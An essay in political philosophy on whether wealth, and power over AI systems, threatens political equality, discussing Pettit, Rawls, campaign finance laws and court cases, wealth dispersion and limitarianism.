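Pettit argues that power matters even if nobody uses it. His example is an employer who could dismiss workers for what they say about the government but lets them speak freely. The workers still speak only with the employer's permission. By the same reasoning, a supplier that could shut down a ministry's main system has power over the ministry even if it has never threatened to do so.

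Critics worry that this makes domination inescapable, since almost any group of people could in principle combine against someone. Pettit replies that domination requires an existing person or group that has the power now. The possibility that several companies will merge and gain such power is a reason for caution, but they do not yet control anyone. He also requires that whoever has the power knows about it. If training has given an assistant a political slant that its developer hasn't noticed, the slant may influence voters, but the developer is not using it to control them.

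Kolodny, by contrast, thinks people become subordinate only if the stronger party uses or welcomes its power, or the weaker party submits out of fear or gratitude. Pettit objects with the example of Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Henrik Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. On Kolodny's view, Nora would have no complaint if Torvald were entirely well-meaning and regretted the power the law gave him over her, even though she would still depend on his goodwill.

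Pettit has the better argument in political cases, because a company's goodwill can end when the company is sold or its board replaces a scrupulous chief executive. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, argues that some of Kolodny's objections to views like Pettit's lose their force on a structural account of domination like Dorothea Gädeke's. Such an account puts less weight on passing opportunities and more on lasting social positions. It would apply more clearly to a supplier whose software a ministry has used for ten years than to a hacker who breaks into its systems for one night.

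Not every unused power is objectionable. Pettit allows that social norms, or the prospect of being shunned, may stop richer people from using some of their powers, even without a law.

Rawls's guarantee concerns people's chances of political influence, so it covers unused power, because a billionaire has a better chance of influence even if she never takes it. For Walzer, her money may be a dominant good, but no one breaks his rule until she uses it to gain power.

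The anticipation test can detect some unused power, but not when officials haven't realised how dependent they are. The evidence then has to come from contracts and technical plans. A supplier has little unused power over a ministry that could replace it in a week, but a great deal if replacement would take two years and pensions would stop in the meantime, even if it has never asked the government for anything.

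## Can law stop money from becoming political power?

Many democracies let people become very rich but restrict what they may do with their money in politics. This approach, called *insulation*, leaves the distribution of wealth alone. Bribery and vote-selling are already crimes almost everywhere, so the harder problem is stopping people from buying influence indirectly, through means such as campaign spending and lobbying. Legislatures have tried seven main ways to limit this.

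| Instrument | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on donations | Limits what one donor may give a candidate, party or committee | Spending by the donor herself |
| Cap on spending | Limits what a candidate, party or outside group may spend on a campaign | Reliance on a few large donors |
| Public funding | Gives parties or candidates tax money | Private money on top |
| Vouchers | Give every citizen an equal sum of public money to assign to a candidate or party | Private money on top, and citizens who don't use them |
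| Disclosure | Makes donors and spenders report what they paid | The spending itself |
| Lobbying rules | Register lobbyists, ban gifts and make former officials wait before lobbying | Influence through advice and friendship |
| Limits on media ownership | Cap the number of outlets, or the audience, that one owner may have | What owners do with the outlets they keep |

### Caps on donations and spending

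Canada caps both donations and spending in federal elections. Companies and unions may not donate, and in 2025 a citizen could give a party at most C$1,750. In the 2021 election, a party with candidates in every district could spend about C$30 million. Outside groups could spend only about C$512,000 during the 2019 campaign. Think Big spent more than fifteen times that amount against Alex Bores alone.

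The United Kingdom has long capped campaign spending but not donations. In 2025 one investor gave Reform UK £9 million, over a quarter of the roughly £34 million that a party contesting every seat in Great Britain could spend in the 2024 general election. A spending cap stops a party with such a donor from vastly outspending its rivals, but the party may still listen closely to what the donor wants.

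Spending caps seem to make elections more open. Alexander Fouirnaies (2021), in *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?*, used records on more than 70,000 candidates for the House of Commons between 1885 and 2019 to compare constituencies where reforms had changed the cap with those where they hadn't. Where the cap rose, fewer people stood, elections became less competitive and incumbents gained a bigger advantage. Avis and colleagues (2022), in *Money and Politics*, found that stricter caps in Brazilian mayoral races attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average. That is close to what Rawls's guarantee requires, though neither study shows whether the winners passed different laws.

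Caps on donations can have side effects. Michael Barber (2016), in *Ideological Donors, Contribution Limits, and the Polarization of American Legislatures*, found that state legislatures were more polarised where individuals could give more, but less polarised where interest groups could give more. Individual donors tend to support candidates with strong views, while many interest groups support whoever is likely to win.

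### Public money and vouchers

Rawls wanted taxes to fund political parties. Many countries allocate such funding in proportion to votes at the last election, which helps established parties more than new ones. Vouchers avoid this problem by letting citizens decide who gets the money.

Since 2017 Seattle has sent eligible residents four $25 vouchers to give to candidates for city office. Candidates who take vouchers must accept limits on donations and spending. Griffith and Noonen (2022), in *The Effects of Public Campaign Funding*, compared Seattle with other cities and estimated that the programme increased the number of donors by 350 percent, total contributions by 53 percent and the number of candidates by 86 percent. They found only suggestive evidence that incumbents did worse. In 2025 voters renewed the programme for ten years.

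Still, fewer than one in ten eligible residents use their vouchers in a typical election. The sociologists Jennifer Heerwig and Brian McCabe found that voucher users resemble the electorate more than cash donors do, but are still somewhat older and better off. The programme also can't stop outside spending. In 2019 Amazon gave nearly $1.5 million to a committee trying to change the city council. Most of the committee's candidates lost, but the outside money led the city to release some candidates from their spending limits.

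The French economist Julia Cagé would combine vouchers with a strict cap on private donations. In *The Price of Democracy* (2020), she criticises a French rule that refunds two-thirds of a political donation through income tax. A rich donor who gives €6,000 pays €2,000, and other taxpayers pay the rest. A donor too poor to owe income tax gets no refund. Cagé would abolish the refund and let every citizen assign €7 of public money a year to a political movement on their tax return. She would also ban corporate donations and cap private ones at €200 a year. In a country of 50 million adults, the vouchers would cost €350 million a year.

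If a citizen made no choice, her €7 would go to parties according to the results of the last election. A tax return is easier to use than a paper voucher, but if as few people made a choice as in Seattle, most of the money would go to established parties, much as it does under ordinary public funding.

In the earlier example, one of ten citizens spends 420, the others spend 20 each, and each citizen's influence is their share of total spending. This example shows why a voucher and a cap work better together.

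| Rule | Richest citizen's influence | Influence of each of the others | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 3% | 600 |
| A voucher of 100 for everyone | 33% | 8% | 1,600 |
| A cap of 40 on private spending | 18% | 9% | 220 |
| Both | 11% | 10% | 1,220 |

The cap does more for equality than the voucher, but by itself it cuts total spending by almost two-thirds, so voters hear much less from campaigns. With both rules, influence is nearly equal and there is twice as much campaigning as at the start. This matters for the free speech objection, which is partly about how much political speech a cap prevents.

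### Disclosure, lobbying and media ownership

Disclosure helps enforce the other rules and lets voters see who is trying to influence them. It also supplies much of the evidence about money in politics. Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen took the figures on Walmart's lobbying in *Wealth and Power* from OpenSecrets, which compiles the reports companies must file. In experiments, Dowling and Wichowsky found that an attack advertisement did less harm to its target when people learned who had funded it. Voters can't respond this way when a nonprofit is allowed to withhold its funders' names.

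Lobbying rules are often meant to limit the value of personal connections. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. Their clients had apparently been paying for the connection as well as the expertise. Canada makes former senior officials wait five years before they lobby, and the United States makes former senators wait two. A former senator can still advise a company's lobbyists during those two years, as long as she doesn't contact her old colleagues on their behalf.

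Laws on media ownership usually limit how many outlets a company can own or how large an audience it can reach. In 2004, for instance, Congress capped the share of American households that one company's television stations could reach at 39 percent. In Walzer's terms, such a cap limits monopoly rather than dominance. It stops one owner from reaching everyone, but owners can still use the stations they have for political ends.

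### The free speech objection

The main American campaign finance law followed the Watergate scandal. Justice Elena Kagan recounts one of the deals behind it in her dissent in the Supreme Court case *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). Richard Nixon's administration had decided against raising milk subsidies. It reversed that decision after meeting dairy industry leaders, and Nixon's aides had them reaffirm a $2 million pledge to his campaign before the increase was announced.

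In 1974 Congress limited donations to $1,000 per candidate in each election. It also limited what candidates could spend, and what anyone else could spend independently to support or oppose them. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on donations but struck down those on spending. Its reasoning was roughly as follows:

1. Reaching a large audience costs money, so a limit on spending reduces how much people can say and how many hear it.
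2. A donation mainly expresses support for a candidate. A donor can still express that support with a smaller gift, and can spend as much as she likes on her own speech.
3. A large donation may be payment for a political favour. Independent spending carries less risk of this because the candidate has not arranged it.
4. Preventing corruption is a good enough reason to limit donations. Giving citizens more equal influence is not a good enough reason to limit spending, because restricting some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others is "wholly foreign to the First Amendment".

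Rawls criticised the decision in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, mainly because of the last step. He thought the Court had failed to see that elections are just only if the political liberties have their fair value. The Court had earlier required electoral districts to have roughly equal populations so that votes would have equal weight. Rawls found it inconsistent to protect equal votes and then let wealth determine how much influence citizens have. He compared *Buckley* to early twentieth-century rulings that protected freedom of contract between employers and workers with very unequal bargaining power.

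Rawls also compared limits on spending to the rules of order in a debate. A chair who gives each speaker five minutes isn't censoring anyone's opinions, and without such rules some people would never get to speak. He set three conditions for regulating political speech. The rules may not restrict its content, they may not place an undue burden on any political group, and they must be rationally designed to secure fair value. A rule is unreasonable if a much less restrictive one would work equally well.

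Defenders of *Buckley* can reply that elections have no neutral chair, because the politicians who set the limits are candidates themselves. Bradley Smith, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, has long argued that limits protect incumbents, since challengers must spend more to become known. It is also unclear how far the law should go to equalise influence. A newspaper owner, a film star and a popular preacher all have more influence than a bus driver, but few people want the government to limit editorials or sermons.

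The British and Brazilian evidence counts against Smith's claim, at least for the limits those countries adopted. A government could still set a limit so low that it mainly helps incumbents, so courts have good reason to check the limits. The newspaper owner is a harder problem. A rich person can buy a newspaper instead of advertisements if spending limits exempt the press, but limits that cover the press give officials power over editorials, which Rawls's condition about content is meant to prevent.

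In *Citizens United* (2010), the Court extended the same protection to companies and unions. A nonprofit corporation wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton, but federal law barred corporations from paying for such material close to an election. The Court struck down the ban by five votes to four, holding that independent spending does not corrupt or appear to corrupt. Eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules. That spring, a federal appeals court made super PACs possible by ruling in *SpeechNow* that if independent spending can't corrupt, neither can donations to groups that only spend independently.

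*Citizens United* ended bans on corporate campaign spending in about half the states, which allowed researchers to compare those states with the others. In *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021) found that states that lost their bans went on to adopt policies friendlier to companies, with no such change in policies that hardly affect companies. This is some of the best evidence that a rule about campaign money can affect the content of law, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that only bribes matter.

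### Fairness as a reason in Canada

Stephen Harper, then the head of a conservative advocacy group and later prime minister, challenged Canada's limits on outside spending, which allowed each group to spend up to C$150,000 nationally and C$3,000 in any one district. In *Harper v. Canada* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada agreed that the limits restricted free expression but upheld them by six votes to three. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows limits on rights that a government can justify in a free and democratic society, and the majority accepted electoral fairness as a justification. It reasoned that if the rich dominate political debate, others have less chance to be heard and voters are less well informed. Parliament did not have to prove that this had already happened, as long as its fear was reasonable.

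The dissenting judges replied that the limits nearly silenced citizens' groups, since running a full-page advertisement once in Canada's major newspapers would have cost about C$425,000. Someone who accepts fairness as a reason for limits could still agree with the dissenting judges. On Makarenko's "moderate" reading of Rawls, for example, much higher limits might be enough.

Canadian courts also use fairness as a reason to strike down limits. Ontario restricted political advertising by outside groups for the twelve months before an election, but restricted advertising by political parties for only six. In 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled by five votes to four that this gave the parties a disproportionate voice and so violated citizens' right to vote. The ruling partly addresses the worry about a neutral chair, because a court that cares about fairness can stop politicians from writing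 rules that unfairly favor themselves.

### American law at the end of 2026

The US Supreme Court has moved further from Canada's position. In 2026 it struck down, by six votes to three, the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. Under Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion, Congress may restrict campaign finance only to prevent *quid pro quo* corruption (the exchange of money for an official act) or its appearance. Congress may not try to "level the electoral playing field" or restrict money because it brings influence over officials or access to them.

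This means American law cannot prevent the best-documented effect of donations, easier access to officials. The Supreme Court regards such access as a normal part of democracy, in which officials respond to the people who support them.

The law still limits a person's direct donations to a federal candidate to $7,000 over a primary and general election. But the same person may also give $44,300 a year to a party's national committee and $10,000 to each of its state committees, a total of more than half a million dollars if she gives to all fifty. Kagan argued that parties can now use such gifts to pay a candidate's bills, so the limit on direct donations will have little effect.

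The majority answered that the law already forbids donors to earmark party donations for one candidate, and that disclosure makes evasion easy to detect. It added that most states let parties coordinate freely and no evidence of corruption had emerged there. The first answer depends heavily on enforcement, and the FEC did not have enough members to rule on the complaint about Leading the Future's Delaware companies. Kagan also thought donors would not need to earmark anything if everyone understood where the money would go.

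A case from Maine tests whether states can limit donations to super PACs. In November 2024, nearly 75 percent of Maine voters approved capping each donor's gifts to a super PAC at $5,000 a year, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Dinner Table Action et al. v. Schneider et al*. In July 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine blocked the cap in *Dinner Table Action et al. v. William J. Schneider et al* (2025). The judge reasoned that if independent spending is too far removed from candidates to justify a limit, a gift to the group that does the spending is even further removed. The cap's defenders had also appealed to "dependence corruption", in which officials come to depend on people other than the voters. That is close to Rawls's concern, but the judge was bound by the Supreme Court's narrower definition of corruption.

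Lessig (2026), a law professor whose organisation joined the case to defend the cap, makes the best argument for it in *If not now, when?*. He argues that *Citizens United* was about the relationship between a candidate and the group that spends the money, who may not coordinate with each other. But no federal law stops a *donor* from talking to the candidate, so a candidate could promise a favour in return for a $10 million gift to a super PAC, even if the super PAC itself never spoke to her.

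The argument is sound but limited, and Maine's defenders could point to two criminal cases involving alleged deals of this kind. Lessig overstates his support when he says the judge acknowledged that such gifts corrupt, because the judge only assumed for the sake of argument that they can be part of a corrupt deal. Lessig also cites a New York Times calculation that billionaires' share of outside spending rose from 0.3 percent at the time of *Citizens United* to 19 percent in 2024.

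The appeals court in Boston heard the case in late July (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*) and apparently had not ruled by early December. Even if Maine wins, billionaires could still buy advertisements themselves, because *Buckley* protects their own spending.

### Making the super-rich choose

Dean Machin (2013) proposes an alternative to regulating each use of money. In *Political Inequality and the "Super-Rich"*, he argues that the super-rich should have to choose between paying a 100 percent tax on the part of their wealth that makes them super-rich and forfeiting some of their political rights.

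The proposal has some appeal for anyone who shares Walzer's concern about the same people winning in every sphere, since nobody could be extremely rich and have full political rights. But Walzer thought political rights should not be for sale, and a billionaire who gives up a right to avoid a tax comes close to selling it. Rawls's priority of liberty rules out the same trade. Machin could reply that the billionaire can keep her rights by paying the tax, but most people would object to making anyone pay for the right to vote.

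A more practical objection is that the right to vote adds almost nothing to a billionaire's influence. Reducing that influence would require her to give up the right to donate, buy advertisements, lobby or own a newspaper. The proposal would then amount to a set of bans for a small group, and she could try to evade them through relatives and companies. She would also keep any leverage she has from being able to close a factory or move her capital abroad. Letting a government take political rights from people above a wealth threshold is also dangerous, because the government can change the threshold.

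### Rules that reach AI capability

Most of these instruments regulate payments, so they reach AI capability only when someone pays to use it. Since October 2025, the European Union has required political advertisements to carry labels showing who paid for them, and has restricted the use of personal data to target them. A party that hired a company to run persuasive chatbots would probably have to follow these rules. They much less clearly apply to a developer that adjusts its own assistant's political answers, because nobody pays it to carry a message. The rules have also had an unintended effect, as Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU instead of complying.

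Other laws require people to disclose that AI made a message. The EU's AI Act requires labels on realistic fake images, audio and video. In 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission applied its robocall restrictions to AI-generated voices, after New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Joe Biden. More than half of US states have passed laws on deceptive AI content in elections, but some of these face the free speech objection too. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that banned such content.

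Labels may prevent some deception about who is speaking, but they don't seem to make AI arguments less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed AI-written policy arguments to about 1,600 Americans. Most of those who saw a label believed it, but the arguments persuaded them about as much as they persuaded people who saw no label. A label helps even less against a slanted assistant, because its users already know they are talking to an AI system.

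The AI Act comes closer to addressing this problem by classifying systems *intended* to influence elections or voting as high-risk, although the duties for that category do not apply yet. A general assistant that helps people with recipes and homework is not intended for that purpose, even if it influences far more voters than a campaign's chatbot.

Requiring political neutrality would address the slant directly. British broadcasters must treat political controversies with "due impartiality", and a regulator enforces this. In July 2025, Donald Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral. His order doesn't cover the assistants that companies offer the public. It also lets officials decide what counts as neutral, so a government could use its buying power to push developers towards its own views.

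A measurable standard would leave officials less discretion. One candidate is Stray's idea of balanced approval, under which people on both sides of an issue should approve of an answer about equally. But an AI assistant could meet this standard by leaving out anything either side dislikes, including well-established facts.

American courts might not allow the government to impose neutrality on AI assistants. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a social media company's choices about which posts to show are protected speech. It has not decided whether an AI system's answers are too. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that they are.

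A law could instead require developers to test their assistants for political slant and publish the results. Courts have been more willing to accept disclosure requirements than limits on speech. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine explained that a campaign disclosure rule can serve the public's interest in knowing who is speaking, even if it does nothing about corruption. But it is far from certain that courts would uphold a testing law, because in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate hate speech and misinformation.

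None of these rules would help a ministry that cannot replace its AI supplier. It would need rules on government purchasing, such as a duty to keep records in a format that rival systems can read and to test a second supplier regularly. These measures would let the ministry switch more quickly, which would weaken any threat to withdraw the system, however rich the supplier was.

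## Is a barrier enough, or must wealth itself be spread or capped?

Donation caps and vouchers are meant to insulate politics from large fortunes without reducing them. The alternative, *dispersion*, protects political equality by spreading or capping wealth itself, as some city republics tried to do by redistributing land. Dispersion is far more disruptive than a limit on campaign spending, so its supporters need to explain why insulation is not enough. Their main argument is that rich people can use their political influence to weaken the rules that should contain it.

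### How wealth can weaken the rules

Many liberal theories of justice assume that the state stands above the economy and sets its rules. Claassen and Herzog (2021), in *Making Power Explicit*, call this the "primacy of politics". If justice requires a higher tax on companies, parliament passes one, and the companies can protest but can't stop it. Claassen and Herzog accept the primacy of politics as an ideal, but object that theorists also treat it as a description of how states work. They think it roughly fitted rich countries in the thirty years after the Second World War and fits today's global economy much less well.

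They propose a "political economy" model instead, in which economic and political power affect each other. The feedback goes roughly as follows:

1. A rich person or company gains influence over politics.
2. They use it to get favourable rules, such as a subsidy, a lower tax or weaker regulation.
3. The new rules make them richer.
4. They can then afford more influence, including over the rules that limit what money may do in politics.

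Claassen and Herzog call this a "feudal cycle", after Adam Smith's account of societies in which a small elite used land to gain political power and political power to gain land. A cycle can also run the other way. If a democratic government keeps economic power fairly small, nobody is strong enough to stop it from keeping it that way.

Claassen and Herzog give the banking crisis of 2007–2008 as one example. Banks in the United States and Britain had taken extreme risks, unlike those in Canada and Australia, and their governments hurried to rescue them. Claassen and Herzog cite research that attributes the terms of the rescues mainly to how much each economy depended on its banks, and much less to lobbying. But the banks had become "too big to fail" partly through their own earlier efforts, so their leverage over governments in 2008 came partly from influence they had gained before.

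The general evidence for the cycle is weaker. Claassen and Herzog cite a study by Gilens and Page, but its data cannot establish whose preferences policy follows. American campaign finance law has become more permissive since 1974, but federal judges, who serve for life and need no donors, made the most important changes. Maine still voted by a wide margin to cap gifts to super PACs. The feedback argument therefore identifies a serious risk, but it does not show that economic forces make the outcome inevitable, an idea Claassen and Herzog themselves reject.

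They also acknowledge that a libertarian could accept the whole argument and draw the opposite conclusion. The economist Randall Holcombe argues that if elites abuse government power, the remedy is to give the government less power. A smaller state would have fewer subsidies to hand out, but it would still have to write and enforce laws on property, contracts and competition, and the rich would still have reason to influence those laws.

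### Larger fortunes need tighter rules

An invented formula shows how insulation and dispersion are related. Suppose that the ratio between two citizens' political influence equals the ratio between their wealth raised to a power *b*:

influence ratio = (wealth ratio)^*b*

The number *b* measures how easily wealth becomes influence. If *b* is 1, a citizen who is a thousand times as rich as another has a thousand times as much influence. If *b* is 0, insulation is perfect and wealth has no effect on influence. The table gives the influence ratio for values in between.

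| Wealth ratio | *b* = 0.05 | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 | 16 |

Suppose nobody should have more than twice anyone else's influence because of wealth. When *b* is 0.1, that limit allows a wealth ratio of about 1,000. If the ratio grows to 1,000,000, as between a fortune of $200 billion and a household with $200,000, the richer citizen has about four times as much influence. To restore the limit at that ratio, the government must halve *b* to 0.05. Larger fortunes therefore need tighter barriers. The government could instead leave *b* at 0.1 and reduce the wealth ratio to 1,000.

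The formula also shows the effect of feedback. If the citizen with a million times as much wealth gets the rules loosened so that *b* rises from 0.1 to 0.15, her influence ratio doubles from four to eight, even though she is no richer.

Nobody has measured *b*, and real influence depends on much besides wealth. But the example suggests that insulation and dispersion can partly replace each other. A country can tolerate large fortunes if its rules are very good, or imperfect rules if its fortunes are modest. Very large fortunes are dangerous when they can influence the politicians on whom the rules depend.

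### What the rules cannot reach

Alì argues in *Enlarging Political Imagination* that insulating politics from wealth works least well where money acts indirectly. He starts from four mechanisms that the philosopher Thomas Christiano described. Money can buy politicians' support, determine which candidates and issues get a hearing, shape opinion, or constrain a government from outside, as when a company threatens to invest elsewhere. Donation limits at least partly address the first two, but they do little about a billionaire who pays for think tanks, research or charities that spread her view of the world.

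One of Alì's examples is the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, founded with his wife Priscilla Chan. It openly tries to influence debates on public policy, and its unusual legal form leaves the couple in control of the money. Alì argues that such projects can change what the public thinks, and that their effect grows with the fortune behind them, though he doesn't claim that they are wrong. He concludes that even Cagé's combination of vouchers and strict donation caps is not enough, and that only a limit on economic inequality will do.

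The philosopher Jeppe von Platz, whom Alì quotes, thinks this conclusion is premature. In his view, whether a country can insulate its politics from wealth is an empirical question, and a critic who says it can't must show that no feasible scheme would work. That burden of proof is unreasonable, because nobody can test every such scheme. But Alì's argument also has a gap. It shows that some influence gets past the rules, not that the influence is enough to matter, and Rawls asked only for *roughly* equal chances.

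A better argument for spreading wealth is that closing its remaining routes to political influence would be dangerous. To stop rich people from shaping opinion through charities, research and newspapers, officials would have to decide which of these were really political. A tax on large fortunes does not require officials to judge what anyone says.

### Why Rawls rejected the welfare state

In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement*, Rawls asked which of five kinds of economy could satisfy his two principles. He quickly rejected laissez-faire capitalism and state socialism with a command economy, because neither aims to satisfy them. The third was *welfare-state capitalism*, in which a few people may own most of the land and companies, while taxes and benefits protect those who do badly in the market.

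O'Neill's *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy* sets out Rawls's three reasons for rejecting this system. First, it lets a small group control the economy and much of political life, so it fails to secure the fair value of the political liberties. Second, it does too little for equality of opportunity. Third, it guarantees a minimum income but has no principle requiring inequalities to benefit the worst off.

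Rawls thought either of the two remaining systems, liberal socialism and *property-owning democracy*, could satisfy his principles. A property-owning democracy is a market economy in which the state keeps ownership of capital widely spread. Rawls took the name from the economist James Meade, who had borrowed it from British Conservatives. In a 1964 book, Meade proposed heavy taxes on inheritances and large gifts, redistribution of the capital on broadly equal terms, and more spending on public education.

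The main difference from a welfare state is one of timing. A welfare state lets the market distribute income and then transfers some of it to people who have little. A property-owning democracy tries to ensure that people already have capital and skills when they enter the market. O'Neill divides its policies into three groups:

- measures that spread productive capital widely among citizens
- taxes on inheritances and gifts, which stop families from passing on large advantages
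- rules that keep private money from corrupting politics

O'Neill uses an example to explain why the first group matters. Suppose a small elite makes all of a society's decisions about investment and production, but taxes and benefits make everyone's income equal. The elite still has the power to decide what jobs exist and what work is like. The transfers may even harm the self-respect of people who come to see themselves as passive recipients.

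Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed giving every young American a one-off grant of $80,000, paid for by inheritance taxes. O'Neill points out that capital could still become concentrated within each generation, because some people would invest their grants successfully and others would lose them. A property-owning democracy would therefore have to keep spreading capital throughout people's lives.

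Yet O'Neill doubts that the fair value of the political liberties requires any of this. Rawls recommended public funding of elections and limits on donations, and a welfare state could adopt both. Since the law defines what owners may do with their property, it could also forbid companies to spend money on politics. O'Neill concludes that Rawls's best reason for a property-owning democracy comes from the difference principle, provided the principle covers power at work and the conditions for self-respect as well as income.

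O'Neill is right that Rawls left out a step. The feedback argument could supply it by giving reasons to expect that a government under pressure from concentrated wealth will not maintain strict rules for long. O'Neill allows for an argument of this kind but warns that it would depend on controversial claims about how politics works, so the disagreement is largely about facts. It may also be less sharp in practice, because actual welfare states have done more than the one Rawls describes. For example, Sweden's Social Democrats and Britain's post-war Labour government went beyond transfers, and public education in many European countries spreads skills before people start work.

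### The case for public ownership

Edmundson thinks that even a property-owning democracy is too risky. He claims that the state cannot guarantee the fair value of the political liberties unless the public owns the means of production. He means only the "commanding heights" of the economy, a phrase he traces to Lenin, not workshops or restaurants.

Edmundson's argument depends on the word *guarantee*. Rawls imagined that people would first choose principles of justice, then write a constitution, and then pass ordinary laws. If the constitution permits private ownership of major industries, legislators have to keep that ownership dispersed, and large owners would try to influence them. He argues that prudent framers would not take this chance. Followers of Rawls must therefore either accept liberal socialism or weaken the guarantee, and if they weaken it, they should reconsider the welfare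 state.

This socialism need not involve central planning. Edmundson mentions a model by the economist John Roemer in which firms still compete for profit and markets set prices and wages. All citizens receive the firms' net earnings as a dividend, and the state steers investment by offering easier credit to some enterprises. Edmundson later argued in a book that considerations Rawls himself set out settle the question in favour of socialism, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *John Rawls Reticent Socialist*.

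Edmundson identifies a weakness in property-owning democracy, but his standard is hard for any system to meet. Rawls noted that a liberal socialist government would have to protect legislators from "government control and bureaucratic power". In Roemer's model, officials who decide which firms get cheap credit have a great deal to offer a governing party seeking to stay in office. Constitutional protection may not last either, because judges can interpret it away. Walzer's warning that groups will compete to control a powerful state also applies here. Framers would have no options left if they had to avoid every arrangement that might lead to domination. If they may accept some risk, they have to compare the risks of private and public ownership, and Edmundson's appeal to prudence does not show which is greater.

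### Spreading the ownership of AI

AI companies could plausibly come to dominate a future economy, and some proposals would give the public a share in them. In 2021 OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested taxing large companies at 2.5 percent of their market value each year. They would pay in shares, and a fund would distribute the proceeds to every adult. Under a more modest scheme that is already law in the United States, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born between 2025 and 2028. The money goes into funds that hold shares in American companies, including several that build AI.

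These plans resemble property-owning democracy because they give people capital rather than a benefit payment. But they spread wealth from AI much more than control of AI. Under Altman's plan, a founder who began with 40 percent of a company would still have about 31 percent after ten years. The public would have about 22 percent, divided among so many people that no one could influence the company's decisions. Even if the founder sold every share, the managers would still decide what the company's assistant told its users. Many small shareholders might find it harder to restrain those managers than one large owner would.

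A public fund that voted its shares as a block would have real control, but government officials would exercise it. Like campaign finance law, dispersion therefore misses political power that comes from running an AI system rather than from spending money. Public ownership gives citizens a formal way to decide how the system is used, but it could also strengthen a government that no longer needs much of their work.

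### A limit on wealth

Spreading capital raises the holdings of people who have little. *Limitarianism*, which the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns introduced, sets an upper limit on what anyone may have. *What, if Anything, is Wrong with Extreme Wealth?* (Robeyns, 2019) gives two reasons for a limit. Money that does nothing for its owner could meet other people's urgent needs, and it threatens political equality.

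The argument about political equality starts from what people give up when they spend money on politics. A poor household that spends $100 on politics may have less to eat. Above some level of wealth, which Robeyns calls the riches line, more money no longer helps a person to flourish. Someone above that line can use her surplus to make donations, hire lobbyists or fund a newspaper and give up almost nothing that matters to her life.

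Gaps in spare money can be much wider than gaps in income. Suppose a household needs $40,000 a year for necessities. A family that earns $50,000 has $10,000 to spare, while one that earns $500,000 has $460,000 to spare. The second family has ten times the income but 46 times as much money it could spend on politics without hardship.

Robeyns considers an objection she connects with Walzer, that we should keep wealth from influencing politics instead of limiting wealth itself. She supports campaign finance reform but doubts that it could cover influence through think tanks or private talks with officials.

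A limit on wealth would be hard to introduce. When Robeyns and several sociologists surveyed the Dutch public, 96.5 percent accepted that a household can have more than it needs for the best possible life. But respondents were very reluctant to let the government cap wages, wealth or inheritances.

### Incentives and efficacy

*Defending the Democratic Argument for Limitarianism* (Timmer, 2018) answers two objections by Alexandru Volacu and Adelin Dumitru. One, the incentive objection, is that a 100 percent tax above the riches line would discourage productive people from working and investing, so the state would collect less for urgent needs. They argue that the tax would also end the good that generous rich people do, such as paying for climate projects or helping new democracies.

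Robeyns accepts part of this. She reports a consensus among economists that a top income tax rate of about 70 percent raises the most revenue. Someone who earns an extra €10 million at that rate pays €7 million in tax and keeps €3 million, which they could spend on politics. At 100 percent they keep nothing, but they may not earn the money at all, and the state then gets nothing. The two reasons for a limit can therefore conflict, because meeting urgent needs favours the lower rate and protecting political equality may favour the higher one.

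Timmer replies that a limit need not take the form of a 100 percent tax. He prefers a scheme by the Italian writer Eugenio Rignano, which taxes inherited wealth more heavily each time it passes to another generation. Suppose a woman inherits €1 million and earns €2 million. When she dies, the state might take 20 percent of what she earned and 60 percent of what she inherited, so her children would receive €2 million. Old fortunes would shrink, but she would still have a reason to work because she could pass on most of what she earned.

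Rignano's scheme answers the incentive objection well, but it weakens the democratic argument in the case of AI. Most large AI fortunes belong to the people who made them. The scheme would let a founder spend her whole fortune on politics during her lifetime and would tax her children lightly when they inherited it, so its full effect would come only a generation later.

Volacu and Dumitru's efficacy objection is that a limit on wealth would not produce political equality. They imagine a society in which everyone has exactly €100,000. One citizen spends her money on an expensive holiday, while another pools hers with friends to influence politics and ends up with much more influence. This fails as an objection to Rawls, because he compares only citizens who are equally motivated, and the one who went on holiday was free to do what the other did.

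Timmer replies that a limit on wealth is only one of several measures. It makes political spending a more similar sacrifice for everyone. It also brings people's interests closer together, so that a citizen who lobbies for herself is more likely to help others too. Wealth tends to bring useful contacts, knowledge and confidence, which campaign finance rules do not affect. And rich people, like everyone else, tend to think that what benefits them is fair. These are sensible reasons to expect some improvement, although Timmer doesn't estimate how much.

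### A ceiling or a gap?

A limit on the richest still allows large differences in wealth below it. In *The Limits of Limitarianism*, Caranti and Alì (2021) argue that a person just under the limit can give up a few comforts and buy far more influence than someone who can barely pay the rent. In their view, the distance between the top and the bottom is what matters, and money does not suddenly become politically useful at the limit.

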